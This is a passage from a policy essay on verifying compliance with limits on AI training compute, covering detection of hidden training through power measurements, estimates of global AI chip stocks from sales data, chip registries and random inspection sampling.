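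The third method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. All three methods depend on honest job descriptions, so the verifier must also check for jobs that the developer has padded with useless operations or declared twice.

Recent experiments on power patterns are encouraging but limited. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current while the chip was idle or doing inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A detector fitted only to these permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

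The detector depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of failing. The verifier therefore has to supervise those recordings. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 an hour. The test used a small model, and its hidden training did not adapt to the detector.

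A power meter for a whole facility is easier to install than a sensor on every GPU. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm is visible in the facility's power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracked the rhythm in simulated data. Its method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

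These figures do not apply to the 5 percent margin. In the simulation, one job accounts for 90 percent of the computing load, and the method has to tell whether that job is training or inference. In both cases, the normal background includes small training runs that make up another 5 percent of the load, so a hidden job of that size could pass as background. Both experiments also treat inference as the permitted work, but in a cluster that has declared a training run, the rhythm of training is expected. The sensors would be more useful in the developer's inference clusters, where undeclared chips might be helping the run.

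### Where the record ends

Even if all these checks succeed and the verifier can trace the model from random starting weights to a final hash, the developer can still copy the finished weights to unattested chips and train them further. The record would contain nothing about the resulting model. Baker and colleagues list, among other constraints, a rule that every model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. This rule would expose the new model if it ran on declared chips, but not if it stayed on hidden ones.

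A separate run needn't involve the first model, and it would leave the sealed record unchanged, as would any hidden cluster that exchanges no data with the listed ones. To limit how large such a run could be, the verifier has to find out how many chips exist outside the listed clusters.

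## Counting all the AI chips that exist

The computing power outside the listed clusters is the world's total minus what the verifier has already found. The calculation resembles a stock check in a warehouse:

unaccounted compute = chips made − chips destroyed or failed − chips located

All the terms are in H100e. "Chips made" means every AI chip produced up to a chosen date. A chip counts as located once the verifier has confirmed that it is at a known site. For a single country, the verifier adds imports to the chips made there and subtracts exports. Unlocated chips can include those in warehouses, in transit or in small clusters that nobody has asked about, so they are not necessarily hidden.

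The amount of unaccounted compute is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose factories have made 20 million H100e, give or take 1 million. The verifier has located 19.5 million and has proof that owners scrapped another 300,000. The best estimate of unaccounted compute is 200,000 H100e, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 1.2 million. Inspecting the known sites again would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of how many chips were made.

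### Estimating sales from revenue

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI works them out from financial reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database sets out the steps. For NVIDIA, the core of the method is one formula:

chips sold = computing revenue × share of that revenue from the chip / average price

NVIDIA reports its computing revenue every quarter. Its comments on earnings indicate roughly how much came from each generation of GPU, and press and analyst reports supply the prices. In the year to January 2025, computing revenue was $102.3 billion. About 80 percent came from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that these GPUs sold for an average of $25,000 to $32,000, which implies sales of 2.6 to 3.3 million in one year. Uncertainty about the price alone makes the estimate vary by about 700,000 chips.

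NVIDIA rarely discloses how many chips it sells, but in late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. This provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in sales to Hopper, which at $25,000 each would be 5 million GPUs. Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million, so Epoch AI assumes somewhat higher prices and estimates 4.3 million.

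Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps because Google buys them through Broadcom. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue and subtracts sales of networking equipment and sales to other customers to estimate that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To estimate the price per chip, it adds up the cost of the parts and applies an estimated profit margin for Broadcom of about 60 percent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This gives a median price of $12,000 for the TPU v7. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50 percent more chips.

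To express this uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input from a plausible range. It reports the median and an interval containing the middle 90 percent of the results. Most intervals span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Independent errors in the estimates for different chips partly cancel in the total, but a mistake that shifts many estimates in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about how often NVIDIA sells whole servers, does not.

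Sales also differ from production. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA held $21 billion of inventory, which the estimates leave out. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. A verifier has to count the other 10,000 or so too, since a chip can be used for training without being sold.

Epoch AI's cumulative total includes failed and retired chips, so it overstates the number still working. For a verifier, overcounting is safer than undercounting. A prover could report working chips as scrapped, so the verifier should subtract a chip only with proof that it was destroyed.

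### A total that grows during the count

The companies that Epoch AI covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it in that year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

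If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 25 million H100e and bring the total to about 45 million. At that pace, factories would ship enough chips for a 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (29,000 H100e) about every ten hours. A three-month-old count would miss several million H100e.

Chips are also getting faster, so the number of units understates the growth in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their computing power at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

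The balance also has to allow for delivery times. Sellers generally record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips may take weeks or months more to reach a working data center. At the 2025 rate, an average delay of one month would mean that more than 800,000 H100e were on their way at any moment. Chips in a hidden cluster could be mistaken for chips still on their way, at least until they were overdue.

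### Dividing the total among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a second database describes how it assigns chips to owners. The five largest buyers of NVIDIA chips are Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. NVIDIA discloses only the combined share of its data-center revenue, usually around half, that comes from these five companies or from the four that rent out computing. Epoch AI divides this share among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending.

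For example, analysts' figures put Meta's share of NVIDIA's data-center revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13 percent for 2025 because an unchanged share would have meant that NVIDIA chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, which seemed unlikely.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large buyers pay less. If hyperscalers have a share h of the market and receive a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

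(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50 percent and d between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Even 3 percent of 10 million H100e is 300,000 H100e.

Some owners disclose enough for a more direct estimate. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, published its GPU count and power capacity for 2023 and 2024. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI used this ratio, with higher wattages for newer models, to convert CoreWeave's later power figures into chips. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 811,000 to 866,000. This estimate is unusually precise, but the interval still spans 55,000 H100e, enough for almost two 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training runs.

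By this method, the five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of NVIDIA's computing power, and roughly a quarter falls into a category called "Other". Epoch AI's *AI chip production* attributes more than 60 percent of all AI compute to NVIDIA, so "Other" contains about 3 million H100e or more. The category probably includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the US, businesses with their own clusters, and scientific laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but there is no full breakdown. Epoch AI calculates "Other" by subtracting the known owners' chips from the total, so the category includes any error elsewhere in the accounts and would also include a hidden cluster whose owner had bought its chips through ordinary channels.

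Even a complete list of owners would not give the last term of the balance. The ownership database does not record which country a chip is in, and it lists rented chips under the cloud company rather than the developer using them. Epoch AI also tracks large data centers, but these contain only a minority of the world's AI compute.

### How precise the totals are

Until April 2026, the "Other" category contained a large error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) attributes it to stale and inconsistent data and to a calculation that did not properly subtract Oracle's NVIDIA chips from "Other", in effect counting them twice. The correction on 15 April removed around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent of the total, and brought the ownership database into line with the sales database.

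If each training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP uses 29,000 H100s, 1 million H100e could carry out about 34 such runs at once. The table compares this mistake with three other errors and gaps in Epoch AI's estimates. Trainium2 is an Amazon AI chip, and Blackwell is the NVIDIA chip generation after Hopper.

| Error or gap | Size in H100e | Equivalent 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|
| Double count of Oracle's chips | 1 million | 34 |
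| First estimate of Trainium2 chips (2.5 million, against 1.4 million disclosed by Amazon) | 730,000 | 25 |
| Estimate of Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025 (2.5 million, against 3 million disclosed by NVIDIA) | up to 1.2 million | up to 40 |
| Chip designers that the database leaves out | up to 2 million | up to 69 |

The Blackwell figure is an upper limit because cheaper, slower models may account for some of the extra GPUs. The last row reflects Epoch AI's judgment that the missing designers probably supply less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. These designers include Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though most are probably far slower than an H100.

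Epoch AI built these databases for researchers and policymakers, and a 5 percent error rarely matters when studying trends. But to detect one hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a verifier has to notice 29,000 H100e missing from 20 million, or about 0.15 percent. Estimates from revenue and prices are far less precise than that. They can expose a large discrepancy, such as owners declaring a quarter fewer chips than the industry appears to have sold, but they cannot rule out a single hidden run.

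To count all the AI chips that exist, the verifier needs a record of each one. If the verifier has only a total, a chip counted twice can hide a missing one. A list of serial numbers exposes both errors and shows the verifier which chip to look for.

### Counting chips at the factory

The factory is the natural place to start such a record. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips at one point in time, either by inspecting data centers or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then monitoring the chips from then on. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many smaller sites, so a verifier might have to find many of them.

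Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated. TSMC alone makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, while dozens of smaller cloud companies buy them. MIRI, the research institute that published the report, makes the same comparison in its *Summary* and notes that many data centers do not train AI.

An inspector could count chips at several stages of production. A fabrication plant prints many copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, on each wafer. The manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies and tests them. It then mounts the dies that pass next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data, in a step called advanced packaging. The finished package goes onto a board and then into a server.

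Wafers are the easiest items to count, but they give only an upper limit on the number of chips because some dies fail. If each wafer has room for 60 dies, 10,000 wafers produce 420,000 good dies at a success rate of 70 percent and 480,000 at 80 percent. If the manufacturer reported 70 percent when the true rate was 80, the inspector could not detect the extra 60,000 dies from the wafer records. The inspector therefore has to count the dies that pass testing and confirm that the manufacturer destroys the rest.

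Packaging gives a count closer to the number of usable chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025. The industry may therefore have had more dies than it could turn into chips. Spare dies still matter, because a packaging plant could use them later. At each plant, the inspector can check a smaller version of the same balance:

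dies received = dies in finished chips + dies scrapped + dies in stock

An inspector can also check the number of chips against the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplied, provided they know which products the memory went into. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, two accelerators can need very different amounts of HBM, packaging capacity and silicon. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and an H200 has 141, so the memory in 141,000 H100s would supply only 80,000 H200s. If a packaging plant received much more memory than its declared chips contain, it may have made undeclared chips.

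Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide a small test of how accurately chips can be counted near the factory. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of them that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI attributes to 2024 gives 1.4 million, the number Amazon later disclosed. Epoch AI's model based on Amazon's data centers gave 1.9 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. This is encouraging but weak evidence for counting near the factory, since it concerns one product and Epoch AI derived the 2024 figure partly from Amazon's total. An inspector inside the packaging plant could count the chips directly instead of relying on a forecast.

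Factory inspection cannot directly count chips made before it began. If inspections started in January 2027 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the 45 million H100e already sold would be about 42 percent of the cumulative total by the end of that year. Later sales would keep shrinking that share without reducing the number of earlier chips that someone might have hidden. The verifier would have to rely on old sales records and inspections of data centers to account for the earlier chips.

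### Chinese chips and the dies from TSMC

A count at TSMC also misses chips made elsewhere. China's main designer of AI chips is Huawei, whose chips are called Ascend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, although real-world performance may differ.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 chips, Bernstein analysts at 700,000 and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 800,000. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, because its estimate is the most detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

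That interval is narrower than the disagreement among the sources. Using Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to no more than about 150,000, both below the interval. The interval describes the uncertainty fairly only if SemiAnalysis is roughly right. A verifier who needed to be confident about the total would have to use a wider range.

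Smaller designers make the count harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists nine besides Huawei, including Cambricon and units of Alibaba and Baidu, and estimates that they account for about 204,000 H100e. Epoch AI's sales database covers only Cambricon among these nine. ChinaTalk estimates the total for all Chinese-designed chips at about 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. This total excludes some companies known to have shipped at least 10,000 chips each, because their chips' specifications are not public.

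ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, including legal imports and estimated smuggling, is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of Epoch AI's global total. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The agreement gives some confidence in the rough size, but the two estimates are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. Customs records also have gaps. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this mismatch as consistent with smuggling.

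Estimates for Huawei may differ partly because they count different chips as Chinese. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may include only chips made entirely within China. Before the US tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei directly, so Huawei got the dies through an intermediary that was TSMC's customer on paper. If Epoch AI is right, chips with foreign parts could explain most of the 600,000-chip gap between the lowest and highest estimates.

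Dies made in Taiwan for an intermediary and then finished in China are easy to miscount. A count of Chinese wafers would miss them, and TSMC's records would list them under the intermediary's name. Adding the dies made in Taiwan to the chips finished in China would count the same silicon twice. Counting every chip at the same stage, such as after packaging, avoids both errors, but inspectors would need access to packaging plants in both China and Taiwan. They would also need access to Chinese fabrication plants, including those of SMIC, which makes Cambricon's chips.

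Even a perfect count at TSMC would have listed the wrong holder for the diverted dies. To detect the diversion, a verifier could ask each customer to show the finished products that contain its dies. It could also take apart chips on the market and identify who made the silicon inside. Either check can trace a missing die to the company that received it only if the factory recorded which dies it delivered to each customer.

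## Registering chips and their owners

A chip registry records the owner and location of each AI chip. The factory makes the first entries by recording the serial number and buyer of every chip it ships. Later entries record each change of holder until the chip is destroyed, and together the entries form the chip's chain of custody. If 29,000 chips go missing, the verifier has their serial numbers and knows the last company known to have held each one.

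### Entries over a chip's life

A registry is useful only while it is up to date, so someone has to report every change in a chip's owner, location or condition.

| Event | Who reports it | What ties the entry to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant and chip designer | Identity fused into the silicon, matched to a printed serial number |
| First sale | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | Serial numbers on the shipping list |
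| Resale | Both parties | Serial numbers, or a signature from each chip |
| Installation | Data-center operator | A signature from each chip, linked to a server and site |
| Lease | Owner, who names the customer | The owner's inventory of the leased servers |
| Repair | Repair center | Serial numbers of the faulty chip and its replacement |
| Failure | Owner | Serial number, since a dead chip usually cannot sign |
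| Destruction | Recycler and a witness | Serial number and the physical remains |

A printed serial number is easy to copy onto another chip. Shavit therefore wants each chip to have a permanent, burned-in ID. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a cryptographic identifier, either embedded in the hardware or linked to the firmware. The hardware version is safer because an owner may be able to replace firmware. A chip with its own key can also sign a random number from the registry, which shows that the person answering has access to the chip and not just its number.

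Both the buyer and the seller should confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could assign chips to a company that never received them. Until the buyer confirms, the chips should stay in the seller's account. Even with a short reporting deadline, many chips would be awaiting confirmation at any moment. If sales in 2026 reach 25 million H100e, as the growth rate suggests, a one-week deadline could leave about 480,000 H100e of new chips unconfirmed.

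In Shavit's design, the last holder of a missing wafer or die is responsible for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same rule to finished chips and argues that it gives every company in the chain a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion, the unauthorized movement of a chip away from its declared buyer or site. The incentive is weak if the last holder is a shell company with nothing to lose, so the registry has to record who ultimately controls each holder, much as banks do for their business customers.

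A lease changes who uses a chip but not who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a registry that left out leases would list most of their computing power under cloud companies. Reporting every hourly rental would be impractical, but a minimum size could keep the number of reports manageable. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40 percent utilization. If that were the minimum, the registry would also have to add up a customer's smaller rentals from different providers.

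Reports of failed chips are the hardest to check. If 2 percent of a fleet of 1 million H100s failed each year, 20,000 chips would leave the registry, more than two-thirds of the number needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever an owner reports that a large number of chips have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition. A stricter rule would keep a failed chip in its owner's account until an inspector or recycler had seen the remains. Repair centers should also report what happens to the faulty chip when they replace it. Otherwise it drops out of the registry, even though someone may later get it working.

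### Who would run the registry

Shavit's directory of chip owners tracks wafers, dies and finished chips from the fabrication plant to their final owner. No single verifier could monitor an international supply chain, so he suggests that a consortium of governments do it on behalf of the others, as the IAEA does with nuclear inspections.

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined a national chip registry in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election. Manufacturers would register high-end chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, and holders would report transfers. US arms-trade regulations already require similar reports. The president could order BIS to set up the registry but generally could not increase the agency's funding without Congress, and BIS was already badly underfunded.

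Convergence Analysis expected manufacturer registration to be easy to enforce because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. That figure covers companies that sell high-end chips. The group notes that most other designers keep their chips and sell cloud access to them. A registry that relied on two or three vendors would therefore miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

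*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a central global database that would record each chip's ownership history, transfers, location and declared purpose. The paper warns that such a system could become merely symbolic without routine and credible verification.

Baker and colleagues would start by having organizations that own large clusters declare them confidentially. The verifier would check the custody of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. They consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. Without one, however, the verifier would find it harder to notice that two owners had declared the same chips.

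| Design | Scope | Operator | Legal basis | Small holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory of chip owners | Specialized data-center chips | Consortium of governments | Agreement among states | Individuals exempt if their total share stays small |
| US registration requirement | High-end AI chips | BIS | Executive order, with broader export rules for transfers abroad | Scope depends on the type of chip |
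| Global custody database | Chips above a performance threshold | Central global registry | Mandatory registration worldwide | Scope depends on the type of chip |
| Ownership declarations | Holdings of thousands of chips | Verifier accepted by the parties | International agreement | Could be exempt |

Exempting small holders from registration spares individuals and universities a lot of paperwork, but exempt owners could pool their chips for a training run. If holdings under 1,000 chips were exempt, 30 owners just below that limit could together have enough H100s for the 100-day run. If only holdings of up to 15 chips were exempt, the same run would take more than 1,900 owners.

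*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry works especially well against training spread over many sites. Such training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, which are hard to hide from a registry that tracks a large fraction of all chips. This is a good argument for a low exemption threshold, but it fails if most of the small sites are exempt. Baker and colleagues address the problem by including large, decentralized collections of chips in their scope. To apply that rule, the verifier must recognize when apparently separate owners are working together.

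A national registry can start sooner because a government can compel its own companies to report, but tracking chips abroad is harder. Convergence Analysis suggests expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Companies that failed to report could then lose access to US suppliers. The group expects substantial resistance from US allies, who may see this as American overreach.

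Countries could also link their registries. If they all used the same chip identifiers, each export in one registry should match an import in another. Linked registries would show which chips had gone unreported, whereas the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records shows only a difference in total value.

Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes one as possible in the near term. That timeline seems reasonable for building a database and writing reporting rules, but accurately recording millions of existing chips would probably take longer.

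### What exists in December 2026

No country appears to operate a true registry of AI chips, and no treaty appears to require one. There are only manufacturers' own records, export licenses and plans for partial disclosure.

NVIDIA's certificates identify individual chips, which gives a future registry a useful starting point. But they don't identify the chips' owners, and NVIDIA often sells chips to server makers that resell them.

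In the United States, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US are exempt, but only if BIS receives monthly reports on the transactions. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date.

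Serial numbers are not on that list. Suppose one report covers 5,000 GPUs sent to Malaysia and a later one covers 5,000 of the same model sent to Thailand. The quantities alone don't show whether these are 10,000 different GPUs or the same 5,000 after a move. BIS could tell immediately if the reports included serial numbers.

The rule also requires a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This US measure multiplies a chip's peak rate by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind. But a license permits a particular transaction or use, without creating a continuing record of each chip, and a chip that needs no license may not be recorded at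 all.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip plants and packaging companies now need a license to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer. The requirement might have helped with the TSMC dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary. But it gives BIS information about unapproved designers, not a count of everything the factories produce.

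Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The Senate version would allow the Commerce Department to keep records of the locations and end users of exported chips, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. Those records would be the closest thing to a US registry, but the bill had not yet passed, and it would not cover chips that never leave the country.

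Malaysia is planning its own law, which would require data centers to disclose their operators, their locations and the number of GPUs they bring in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

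The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A count of imports would not reveal this, because it does not record chips leaving the country. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the technology site Tom's Hardware pointed out that the minister did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers. Without serial numbers, the authorities could not match a chip found in another country to its entry in Malaysia.

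### Who may read the registry

A full list of chips and owners would contain information that companies and governments normally keep private. A competitor could use it to estimate how large a model a company can train, and a supplier could see how urgently a customer needs more hardware.

Most data-center operators in Malaysia have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times. Operators that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan thinks the first priority should be a secure and confidential way to report.

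Baker and colleagues consider ownership data less sensitive than data about what the chips do, because data about the chips' activity can include a developer's model weights and algorithms. A thief could use stolen weights directly but would gain far less from a list of serial numbers. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of data apart, and the registry doesn't need to contain weights, code or training data.

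Shavit would leave personal computers and consumer GPUs out of the registry, because monitoring them would mean policing how individuals use their own machines. Governments may object to a registry run by another country. If the US ran it, a company in Europe might have to report to Washington when it sold chips to its neighbor. An international operator would ease that concern, but a single database covering every country would be an attractive target for hackers.

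The registry might even help an enemy choose military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection can reduce the danger. However, data centers are usually much easier to damage than hardened missile silos. The largest data centers are already visible from space, so a registry would reveal most about smaller or less conspicuous sites, which are also the ones a verifier most needs help finding.

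How serious these risks are depends on who can read the list. There are four broad options:

- Each government sees only the chips in its own territory.
- All governments in the agreement see the whole registry.
- Approved inspectors and researchers see the parts they need.
- Everyone can read it.

A public registry would let outside analysts look for errors, but it would keep nothing secret. If governments see only their own entries, they can protect their companies, but nobody can check the global total. A reasonable compromise would be to publish only the totals and let the international verifier see individual entries.

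Cryptography could limit access further. Owners could publish a hash of each entry, computed from the chip's identity, owner, location and a secret random number. This would commit the owner to the entry without revealing it. When an inspector selected a chip, the owner would reveal its entry and random number, and the inspector would check that they produced the published hash. Without the random number, someone could uncover entries by hashing likely combinations of chip, owner and location and comparing the results with the published hashes.

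If two owners claimed the same chip, hashes alone would not reveal it, because each entry would have a different hash. To find duplicates, owners could submit their full lists to a computer that both sides had secured. It would compare the lists and output only the serial numbers that appeared twice or not at all. Baker and colleagues suggest that secured clusters and confidential computing could protect ownership declarations in this way.

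This protection weakens with every inspection. If an owner's chips are spread evenly over five sites, a random sample of 78 entries will almost certainly reveal all five addresses. The parties would still have to trust the inspectors to keep those addresses secret.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals to record chip serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are very difficult to alter. This would help if the parties did not trust any single operator to maintain the list. But a blockchain would not stop an owner from entering false information.

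### Missing factories and existing chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that auditing every chip is unnecessary, because a frontier training run uses so many that random audits would probably turn up evidence of diversion. This works only for registered chips, because an auditor who picks serial numbers from the registry will never pick a chip that nobody entered.

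For new chips, the registry is complete only if it covers every factory that can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the sizes used for efficient AI chips. That number is manageable, provided governments can also detect new factories. He suggests watching the supply of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers.

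Missing even one major producer would leave a large gap in a registry. If the registry covered TSMC but not the plants that supply Huawei, it could omit hundreds of thousands of chips a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2025 output alone would be enough for about 18 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each.

Existing chips are harder to register because they have already left the factory. Baker and colleagues think the owners and locations of many could be verified retroactively. In a practical process, manufacturers would first list the chips they had made and the first buyer of each. Current owners would then register their chips by a fixed date. Chips with suitable keys could sign a challenge, while older ones would need an inspection or other evidence. The verifier would compare the manufacturers' lists with the owners' registrations and trace any unclaimed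 chip forward from its first buyer.

Suppose manufacturers list 10 million chips. Owners register 9.6 million and prove that another 100,000 were destroyed. That leaves 300,000 unclaimed serial numbers. Some of these chips will be broken, in storage or held by exempt owners, so an unclaimed number is a reason to investigate but not evidence of a violation. If investigators resolved 90 percent of the cases, 30,000 chips would still be missing, about enough for the 100-day run.

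Owners also need a reason to register their chips. A government could offer an amnesty for chips registered before the deadline and impose penalties afterward. Buyers of new chips could pay a deposit and get it back in yearly installments as long as the registry entry stayed accurate. At 5 percent, the deposit on a $30,000 chip would be $1,500, so someone hiding 29,000 such chips would lose about $44 million on hardware worth $870 million. A deposit would encourage ordinary owners to keep their entries up to date, but a well-funded violator could treat it as a small extra cost.

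Nobody paid a deposit on the chips already in use, so finding them depends largely on manufacturers' records. If a manufacturer refuses to provide its records or no longer has them, its missing chips will not even show up as unclaimed serial numbers.

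## Checking that registered chips are where the register says

A registry entry shows where an owner said a chip was, and the chip may have moved since. The verifier can check the location by sending an inspector to look for the chip, or by having a server send it a signal and time the reply.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a fraction f of the registered chips are missing from their declared sites. If inspectors pick n entries at random and look for those chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

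1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1 percent of the chips in a large registry are missing, 300 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one missing chip, whatever the registry's exact size. However, 1 percent of 10 million chips is 100,000, more than three times the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance of detecting that 29,000 chips are missing.

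| Chips in the registry | Share missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.9% | 102 |
| 10 million | 0.29% | 1,030 |
| 45 million | 0.064% | 4,650 |

If inspectors find all n chips they look for, the same formula lets the verifier be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3/n of the registered chips are missing. After a thousand successful checks on a registry of 10 million, up to about 30,000 chips could still be missing.

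Inspectors have to pick individual chips at random, rather than pick a few sites and check chips there. Suppose 1,000 sites are registered as holding 10,000 chips each, but ten of them are empty. Inspectors who looked for 100 chips at each of three random sites would make 300 checks but have only a 3 percent chance of visiting an empty site.

In Shavit's procedure, the inspector compares the serial number burned into the chip with the number on the list. A match shows that the owner still has the chip and hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the chip's logs and looks for physical signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors inside the data center can remove the storage from the server and send the rest to a neutral site.

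Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. By his estimate, catching any run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year, and so about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. His scheme needs so many checks because an inspector has to find a chip that took part in the run and saved a fingerprint of it. Checking only locations takes much less work, and the 1,030 checks in the table would take one inspector about a year.

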